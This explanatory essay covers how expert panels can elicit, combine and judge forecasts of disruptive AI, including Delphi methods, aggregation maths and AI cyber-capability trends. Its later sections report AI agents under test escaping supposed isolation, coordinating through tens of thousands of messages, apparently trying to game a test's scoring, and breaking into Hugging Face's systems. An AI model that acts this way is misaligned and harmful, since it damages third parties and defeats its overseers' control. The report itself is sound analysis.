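Forecasters disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel give an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date if that happens is 2050. Superforecasters say 2047. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed a date of October 2032 for a system that must, among other things, answer expert questions and assemble a Lego set. Half of AI Digest's respondents chose 2030 or earlier. Their definition covered every task and was one of the most demanding, so differences in definition cannot explain why their date was the earliest.

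In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, including those from AI.

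One reason is that people who expect AGI at very different dates can agree about next year's benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly over how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about progress towards it. Questions about revenue, automation of research or other effects outside the laboratory might settle that dispute, but forecasters have answered far fewer of these than questions about benchmarks, which would not settle it.

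Metaculus has the longest record of scored forecasts on AI, but that record is also small. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, only 56 of them about AI. The crowd's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but their advantage was about 30 per cent smaller on the AI questions, which may just have been harder.

The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. They will score 0.98 and 0.83 respectively if he has, and both will score below 0.01 if he hasn't.

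## How should a panel draw out and combine its members' judgements?

In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. A panel can get the same benefit if its members don't just defer to the most senior person. The best-known safeguard against this is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Members answer questions privately, read one another's answers and reasons without names attached, and answer again. After two or three rounds, the organisers average the final answers.

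Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the method's aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Reliability and consensus are separate goals, because a panel can easily come to agree without becoming more accurate.

### Choosing the members

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend between 5 and 20 experts whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. Experiments with Delphi groups of 3 to 11 people found no clear difference in accuracy, so the variety of experts probably matters more than their number. A panel on disruptive AI needs people who train models, people who defend networks or run hospitals, and a few forecasters with good track records.

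Expertise helps only within its own field. In one experiment, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions about their own work, and less accurate on other questions. Rowe and Wright also warn that experts are better at judging the present than at predicting change.

The people who know most about the next AI models work for the companies that sell them. Excluding them would deprive the panel of much of that knowledge, but their employers gain or lose from what it concludes. On questions that affect a member's employer, the panel could hear that member's evidence but leave their estimate out of the combined one. Alternatively, it could publish the result with and without these members' estimates. Researchers who are famous for a warning, or for dismissing one, also have a conflict of interest because their reputations are at stake. Private answers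 let them change position without embarrassment, though the organisers still need to know who gave each answer so that they can score it later.

### The wording experiment

AI Impacts' surveys show how much forecasts can depend on a question's wording. In 2023, the 1,714 researchers asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For the 774 asked about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The gap was more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys, beginning with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a 50% chance for occupations within 122 years.

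Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the task and occupation dates. Before the occupation question, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The experiment measures the size of the effect but can't show which of these differences caused it. For a 10 per cent chance, the dates were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, so the wording should matter less to a panel that asks about nearer events.

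The same survey contains a second, cleaner comparison. A random half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of each milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the task question, the answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years in the first format and within 34 years in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give both equal weight.

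A small panel can ask each member for judgements in both formats, show them where their answers conflict, and let them decide what they believe, which is better than averaging the two formats. Rowe and Wright recommend checks of this kind for any set of probabilities. For example, if a member's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 130 per cent, at least one of them must be wrong. Such totals tend to grow as the list of outcomes gets longer.

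Questions should also make members think about similar past cases. Rowe and Wright cite a study in which 80 per cent of entrepreneurs rated their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, though as few as 33 per cent of new businesses survive. A member asked about a sudden jump in AI could first estimate how many of the last hundred leading models were far above trend, then consider how the next one might differ.

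### Taking private estimates

The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed, adds a conversation to the Delphi method. Its name stands for four steps:

1. Investigate: members study the question and privately give a first estimate with their reasons.
2. Discuss: they see everyone's estimates without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of any different readings of the question.
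3. Estimate: they privately give a second estimate, with no obligation to agree.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates by formula.

To estimate a quantity, each member gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow.

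Suppose a member expects next year's best score on a benchmark to be between 50 and 80, with a best guess of 70, and is 60 per cent confident in that range. To compare this with other members' ranges, the organisers can stretch it to 90 per cent confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 40 to 85. For a yes-or-no event, members give low, high and best estimates of its probability.

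### Sharing reasons and revising

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of the Delphi method in which members filled in four questionnaires, and those whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to defend or reconsider them. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converged strongly from round to round. Members may converge because they have learned something, or because staying close to the average feels safe.

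An experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) separates these two possibilities. Before answering again, some participants saw only the group's average, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to move them towards the truth. The other two groups made larger changes that didn't tend to improve their forecasts. A panel should therefore circulate reasons from every member. If only the outliers have to explain themselves, the procedure puts pressure on them to conform, and nobody learns when two members have reached the same number for opposite reasons.

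Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough. A panel should stop once answers are stable, even if they are still far apart, because more rounds would only wear down people who have good grounds for disagreeing. Members also drop out at each round. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites reports of drop-out above 90 per cent in some studies. If the dissenters leave, the group will seem to have reached agreement even though nobody has changed their mind. The organisers can check for this by recalculating the first-round results using only the members who stayed.

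### Does the procedure make forecasts more accurate?

Delphi probably improves a group's judgements, though not by much. Rowe and Wright counted studies and found that Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five, worse in one, and equally well in two. Compared with a simple average of judgements from people who never interacted, it did better in twelve, worse in two, and equally well in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, and each ran Delphi a little differently. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

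In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) tested these methods directly by having 227 students, in 44 groups, estimate ten factual percentages. Some groups simply met and talked. Nominal groups wrote down estimates, talked, and then gave final estimates, much as in IDEA. Prediction-market groups traded contracts whose prices served as the group's estimates.

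Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and matched them on eight. Prediction markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. However, Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts. In the laboratory, only Delphi clearly improved on a simple average of members' estimates. The students preferred talking in person and liked the markets least, which matters if a panel's members are busy volunteers.

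Delphi's main purpose is to protect people from the influence of seniority and strong personalities. The students in these experiments were equals, so the results may understate Delphi's value to a panel of professors, executives and officials. The choice between Delphi and IDEA matters less. Among the studies that Rowe and Wright review, two found that groups that talked between estimates did better than Delphi, one found that they did worse, and three found no notable difference. A panel could reasonably discuss a question aloud when it is confusing, and exchange views in writing when members differ in rank.

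### When members still disagree

Some panels look for disagreement from the start. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a "Policy Delphi" in which 29 European AI experts answered two rounds of questions in mid-2024. The first round was designed to find the issues that divided them most.

The next step is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change an opponent's mind. Suppose one member gives a disaster a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 2 per cent. They consider whether an AI system will run a small company unaided by the end of 2027. The worried member gives this a 75 per cent chance, and would move to 70 per cent if it happened and 30 per cent if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 10 per cent chance, and would move to 11 or 1 per cent. Each set of answers has to average out to the member's present view:

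0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 and 0.10 × 11 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.

If no AI system manages it, the gap between them shrinks from 58 points to 29. If one does, the gap grows to 59, because the worried member expected it and the sceptic's estimate changes only a little. They have found a good test of the worried member's view, but they still need one that would change the sceptic's estimate substantially.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, brought together 22 people who were either concerned about AI or sceptical of the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Neither group's views changed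 much during the study. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Patient discussion did not settle the argument, but the result is still useful to a panel. The members' disagreement probably rests on broad assumptions that no event in the next few years will test, so the panel can stop arguing about those assumptions and spend its meetings on questions where evidence could change someone's mind.

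### Should better forecasters count for more?

Rowe and Wright advise giving every member equal weight, because panels seldom have a record good enough to justify unequal weights. Members' own ratings of their expertise are a poor substitute, since some studies have found that these ratings predict accuracy but most have not.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to create such a record. Members answer the real questions and also ten or more test questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, a member gives a median estimate, a lower limit that they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and an upper limit that they think it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Over 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated member would expect one true answer below the lower limit, nine between the lower limit and the median, nine between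 the median and the upper limit, and one above the upper limit. The table compares three invented members with this ideal.

| Member | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.27 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.00001 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that nobody can earn a large weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Members whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, often 0.05, get no weight. C gets none because 11 of the 20 answers fell outside C's ranges, when only two should have. If B's information score is twice A's, B's weight is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 and A's is 0.97,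 which gives B about 36 per cent of the total.

Tests that hold back some of the known answers have mostly favoured Cooke's weights over equal ones, although an early check by the decision analyst Robert Clemen raised doubts. For an AI panel, suitable questions are hard to find. Forecasts of next quarter's benchmark scores would show whether a member's ranges are well calibrated, but would reveal little about how well they judge the way hospitals or armies will respond. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to beliefs about long-run risk, so there would be little reason to rely on weights earned on short-run questions to settle long-run ones.

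Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions over months or years, which builds a record of each person's accuracy. From 2011, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament on world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. When combining forecasts, they also gave more weight to proven forecasters and moved the combined forecast further from 50 per cent.

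This last adjustment makes sense when people hold separate evidence. If two members start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that justifies 70 per cent, together they justify 84 per cent. If both rely on the same article, the combined estimate should stay at 70 per cent. Members of an AI panel mostly read the same papers and see the same benchmark scores, so the panel should adjust sparingly, if at all.

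A forecasting tournament with a single prize for the top forecaster rewards bold guesses, because a cautious and honest entrant rarely comes first. Competitors also have a reason to keep their best evidence to themselves. Paying forecasters for average accuracy and scoring them partly as a team reduces both problems.

### Five answers and three results

Suppose that five members put the chance of some event at 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The mean is 21 per cent and the median is 10. A third method averages the odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five odds are 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is the fifth root of their product:

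(0.020 × 0.053 × 0.111 × 0.429 × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.15.

Odds of 0.15 correspond to a probability of 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13 per cent. The table shows how the three results change when one answer changes.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 30, 60 | 21% | 10% | 13% |
| The 60 becomes 90 | 27% | 10% | 18% |
| The 2 becomes 0.01 | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| The member who said 60 leaves | 12% | 7.5% | 8% |

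The mean is defensible when any member might be right and nobody can tell which. It suits decisions about large losses, because a minority's warning still affects the result. The median is safer if some members may have misread the question or exaggerated to influence the outcome, but it doesn't reflect how worried a minority is.

The geometric mean of odds is most reasonable when members have weighed different evidence carefully. New evidence multiplies a person's odds, and if it doubles every member's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, which isn't true when a panel takes the mean of the probabilities. The method's weakness is that it is sensitive to answers close to zero or 100 per cent. One member who carelessly writes 0.01 per cent cuts the result from 13 to 5 per cent, and a member who writes zero makes the result zero whatever the others think.

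A panel should choose how to combine its members' estimates before it sees them. If a government has promised to act on any risk above 10 per cent, and the mean estimate is above that threshold but the median isn't, a chair who chooses between them afterwards can decide whether the government acts.

It should also publish the five answers. A panel whose members all said 21 per cent would have the same mean but would be giving quite different advice. From the five answers, readers can see that one member has a reason to be very worried and another has a reason not to be, and they can ask for both reasons. The 2009 panel's chairs did not give their readers that opportunity.

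### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The largest recent attempt to do all this for AI comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, a good rate for this kind of study. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments.

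For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and one in which they also make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the highest-rated risks.

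| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five remained above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. The experts thought AI users and the wider public were most exposed, and that developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities were most responsible for acting.

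"Catastrophic" covers anything from a financial loss of just over $100 billion to a threat to humanity's existence, so the experts' 21 per cent is not their estimate of the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, which left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion in no category. They also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

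The figures are averages, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. A minority with very high estimates can raise an average a lot, as the member who said 60 per cent did above. The intervals in the table don't show how far apart the experts were, only how precisely the study estimated the average. The study publishes its data, so anyone can calculate the medians. Saeri and colleagues suggest following up the remaining disagreements with adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together.

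They also left out a useful question. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion, because the risks overlap and they did not ask the experts for the combined chance. Asking would have been a valuable check, because an expert who gave high figures for many separate risks but only 25 per cent for at least one catastrophe would have had to explain how the risks overlapped or lower some of the figures.

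The choice of experts probably pushed the numbers up. Some nominated themselves, only 20 per cent of those whose invitations the team could track completed the survey, and people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and say they chose specialists over people with forecasting records. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Only nine participants gave a leading AI company as their employer, which limited one conflict of interest but left the panel with little inside knowledge.

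Even the definition of agreement is unclear. For ratings of exposure and responsibility, consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median. More than 60 per cent also had to be exactly on the median according to the main text, but more than 50 per cent according to the supplement. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* lists inconsistent definitions of consensus among the method's general weaknesses. A panel can avoid this problem by publishing its definition before the first round.

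The results came out in June 2026, seven months after the experts gave their last answers. In between, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of trend on security benchmarks. The experts had therefore judged the risk of cyberattacks without knowing about this model. A panel on AI could publish its numbers within days of the final round and the commentary later.

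## How can a panel judge which advances would be disruptive?

The experts in the MIT Delphi study estimated the probability of broad harms such as cyberattacks, but they did not have to name the new AI ability that would cause those harms. A panel on disruptive advances has to link each advance to its effects, and the size of a technical gain is a poor guide to the size of its effects. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles put nobody out of work, while a fall in the price of an existing ability can make it available to millions of people.

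### Three meanings of "disruptive"

The best-known definition of disruption comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor who studied why successful companies lose their markets. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* explains his argument that good managers can fail by doing the right things, because a company that listens to its customers may ignore a rival's product that they don't yet want. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to his research on disk drives. Established makers usually led when an innovation improved something customers already valued, such as storage capacity, while new firms led when a drive was no better by that standard but was smaller, lighter and tougher.

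Christensen calls an innovation "sustaining" if it improves what existing customers value. A "disruptive" one starts out worse by their standards, wins customers at the cheap end of the market or people who previously bought nothing, and then improves. An innovation can therefore have a huge effect without being disruptive. According to the World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* (2016), Christensen did not consider Uber disruptive, despite its effect on the taxi trade. By the same logic, an expensive AI system that replaced half of a bank's lawyers might be sustaining.

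That distinction is of little help to a panel, but the panel should use another of Christensen's points, that no innovation is disruptive in itself. The internet made mail-order firms' existing business more profitable, but it threatened shops that could not use it to cut their costs. So a panel has to specify whom an advance would disrupt.

The committee that Horvitz addressed in January 2009 chose a broader definition. Its report for two American defence agencies, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), defines a disruptive technology as one that "triggers sudden and unexpected effects". This definition combines properties that a panel needs to judge separately, since an effect can be severe even if everyone expected it.

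The National Research Council's committee applied "sudden" to a technology's effects, because the invention itself may be old. The internet's foundations date from the 1960s, but it took almost three decades to open to commercial use, and it became disruptive only with the web browser. Many experts called the personal computer a passing fad until VisiCalc, the first important spreadsheet, gave people a reason to buy one. The committee points out that a technology can become disruptive merely by crossing a tipping point in price or performance. Some technologies never become disruptive. The Segway scooter worked but few people wanted one, and cold fusion did not work. The committee admits that most forecasting methods are poor at predicting such failures, though it thinks listening to sceptics may help.

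Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, leave speed out of their definition. They call AI transformative if it could bring about "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources available. They distinguish three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
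- Transformative AI changes most important areas, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI changes the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did.

They think wider use of existing AI for surveillance could reach the lowest level without any further technical progress.

These levels let a panel state how large an effect it is forecasting, but they don't measure disruption. Electricity transformed the world over decades, which gave institutions time to adapt. A week-long failure of a country's payment system would be highly disruptive but might leave no lasting change. A panel should therefore judge separately how many people an effect would reach, how severe it would be, how fast it would happen, and whether anyone could reverse it.

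### The National Research Council's forecasting system

The defence agencies wanted advice on a "persistent" system, one that keeps updating its forecasts and preserves the old ones so that users can compare them with events. The committee proposed eight steps:

1. Define the goal by finding out what the forecast's users need.
2. Decide which people and resources the work requires.
3. Choose forecasting methods, and use them to list as many potential disruptions as possible, along with their likely precursors.
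4. Gather information continually from experts and data, and check it for bias.
5. Rank the technologies by potential impact and by how soon they might arrive, then decide which signals to track and what level of each should count as a warning.
6. Improve the tools that pick out unusual results and weak signals from the noise.
7. Give decision makers a way to adjust their plans as the probabilities change.
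8. Check the forecasts against events, and improve the methods.

The committee recommended building such a system in phases over several years, and the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) sketched some designs. It also warned that forecasters tend to consult established experts and overlook the young researchers and entrepreneurs who produce many new technologies.

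The fifth step is the weak point because the committee gives no method for estimating impact, only a list of questions, such as whether a technology delivers a previously unavailable capability, combines with other technologies or requires users to change their behaviour. Almost any successful AI product would meet several of these criteria, so the list can't do much to rank them. The committee's most useful question is "What else?", which it recommends asking about any technology that might cross into a new field. Researchers built the internet to communicate and share computers, for example, and criminals now use it to deliver cyberattacks.

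### Six questions about each advance

A panel can make the fifth step workable by answering six questions in order. The answers below are for an invented example.

1. What is the ability? An AI system can draft a competent legal claim for less than a dollar.
2. What use does it enable? People can bring small claims that were never worth a lawyer's fee.
3. Who could use it? Anyone with a phone could, as could companies that file claims in bulk.
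4. What else do they need? The courts have to accept electronic claims and charge low fees.
5. How fast can defences or institutions adapt? The courts need two years to change their rules and hire staff.
6. How likely is the disruption by each date? The panel sees a 5 per cent chance that the number of claims will double by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by the end of 2028 and 50 per cent by the end of 2030.

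The last two answers give a deadline. If the courts will accept a 20 per cent chance of being caught unprepared, they must be ready by the end of 2028, so they must start by the end of 2026. Preparing for a disruption twice as large can wait if the remedy takes only two weeks. The panel should therefore rank advances by deadline as well as by size. The disruption here doesn't require a sudden advance, since drafting a claim is close to what AI can already do.

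The questions also separate what AI can do from whether it is used, a distinction that even careful writers find hard to keep. AI Impacts told the AI researchers it surveyed to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless treat the researchers' date of 2116 for automating every occupation as a forecast of economic deployment as well as capability. A labour ministry that did the same would wrongly assume that the date already allowed for employers being slow to adopt AI.

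### Effects at a given level of progress

A panel member who expects AI to have little effect on jobs may think that AI will improve slowly, or that employers will do little with it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated these two reasons by asking for forecasts conditional on a stated level of AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

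Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or even days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not anyone was using it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

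Respondents then forecast the American economy once overall and once for each of the three scenarios. The table shows median forecasts for yearly growth in 2045–2049 and for labour force participation in 2050. Participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6 per cent in early 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation, overall | Participation if progress is rapid |
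|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even in the slow scenario, economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2 per cent by 2050, mostly for reasons such as ageing. In the rapid scenario they expect it to be another 4.2 points lower, a difference of about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

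Conditional forecasts are especially useful when opinions about AI change. The economists' figures imply participation of about 58.8 per cent if progress isn't rapid, because

0.14 × 55.0 + 0.86 × 58.8 = 58.3.

If the panel later raised the chance of rapid progress to 50 per cent, it could recalculate without a new survey:

0.5 × 55.0 + 0.5 × 58.8 = 56.9.

This is only approximate, since medians don't combine exactly as averages do.

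Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from what they thought highly capable AI would do, and less from how soon they expected it. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If the survey is right, a panel that discusses only timelines neglects the larger disagreement. For the rapid scenario, the economists' combined range for labour-force participation in 2050 runs from below 45 to about 65 per cent. In their combined forecasts, economic growth has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 8.4 per cent a year, less than half the rate that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires.

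Only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey. The scenarios stop in 2030, so anyone forecasting 2050 had to make their own assumptions about AI over the following twenty years. National averages can also hide a disruption. A cyberattack that closed ten hospitals for a week would barely affect annual economic growth, so a panel should ask the same kind of conditional question about narrower outcomes, such as days of hospital closure.

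### Does slow adoption soften a jump?

The economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the spread of those products through society. Methods may improve suddenly, but companies still have to make products reliable, workers have to learn new habits, and organisations have to change their rules. Adoption is rightly slower still where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners rearranged production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

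Suppose a new system spreads to another 5 per cent of hospitals each year. If a sudden advance makes it available four years early, the share of hospitals using it in any later year will be at most 20 percentage points higher than it would have been. The share will still grow by 5 points a year, so hospitals will have to start adapting sooner but not adapt faster.

AI may not have to spread as slowly as factory motors did. A company can put a new model into software that millions of people already use, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that paying for an AI model is easier than reorganising a business around it. Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on such reorganisation, which probably include most productivity gains.

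The argument that slow adoption limits disruption works much less well for harms that need no wide adoption. Nuclear weapons changed warfare when one country had a handful of them. An AI tutor has to reach millions of pupils to change a country's education, but a single user can launch a damaging cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. That is true, but organisations have to adopt those defences first. If small firms and hospitals take years to improve their security, slow adoption will prolong the danger as well as delay AI's benefits.

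### The six questions applied to cyberattacks

In May 2026 a panel could have answered the question about ability with figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and estimates their time horizons for hacking tasks at 80 per cent success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that these capabilities were advancing much faster than expected.

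Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Extending the two trends from there gives horizons of about 30 and 48 minutes for mid-May 2026. Yet Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed human experts on only some of them. Because its longest task takes twelve hours, AISI could not measure how far the model's ability extended, or tell whether the two new models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

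AISI addressed the question about use with a simulated attack on a company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports the institute's observation that the best models of two years earlier could barely do beginner-level hacking tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

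The simulations help show what else an attacker would need. Each model started with access to the network, and nobody was defending the network. A real attacker would also have needed a way in and a way to avoid detection. The companies still controlled access to the strongest models, though AISI thought that access might spread.

Defenders were unlikely to adapt fast enough. If an organisation needs six months to overhaul its security, the horizon grows in that time by a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one.

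The panel could then have estimated the chance that, by the end of 2026, an AI agent would break into a real organisation's network without a person directing each step. Suppose that it gave a 90 per cent chance that the ability was sufficient, a 70 per cent chance that someone would then use it this way, and a 90 per cent chance that at least one target's defences would then fail:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.57.

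These figures are invented, and they cover only the routes that the panel has thought of.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Within two months, AI agents attacked a real company in a way this calculation leaves out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

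METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, their main aim was apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. No criminal was involved, and the attack didn't depend on anyone adopting a product.

A panel that asks only which people could use an ability would miss this. It should also ask what the system might do with the ability unprompted, including during testing. If the panel had given that route a separate and independent 20 per cent chance, its total would have been

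1 − (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.20) = 66 per cent.

The breach was disruptive for OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, but much less so for the public. It reaches Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level only if it permanently changes how companies test AI.

### Who had foreseen what?

OpenAI's safety framework has its own warning levels for cyber capabilities. "High" means roughly that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of usable weaknesses. "Critical" means roughly that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help. As a precaution, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated that model as High on 5 February 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. The seven months between these ratings don't measure the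 rate of progress, because OpenAI had not established in February that the earlier model met the High threshold.

| Development | Earlier warning | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| AI that plans and carries out attacks in secret | The 2009 panel warned of criminals using it | 17 years, with no date or probability |
| Agents under test getting round their set-up | OpenAI reported a minor case with its o1 model in September 2024 | 22 months |
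| First model treated as High | OpenAI said in December 2025 that its coming models might reach this level | 8 weeks |
| Mythos Preview's results | AISI's trend in February 2026 pointed the right way but rose too slowly | About 2 months |
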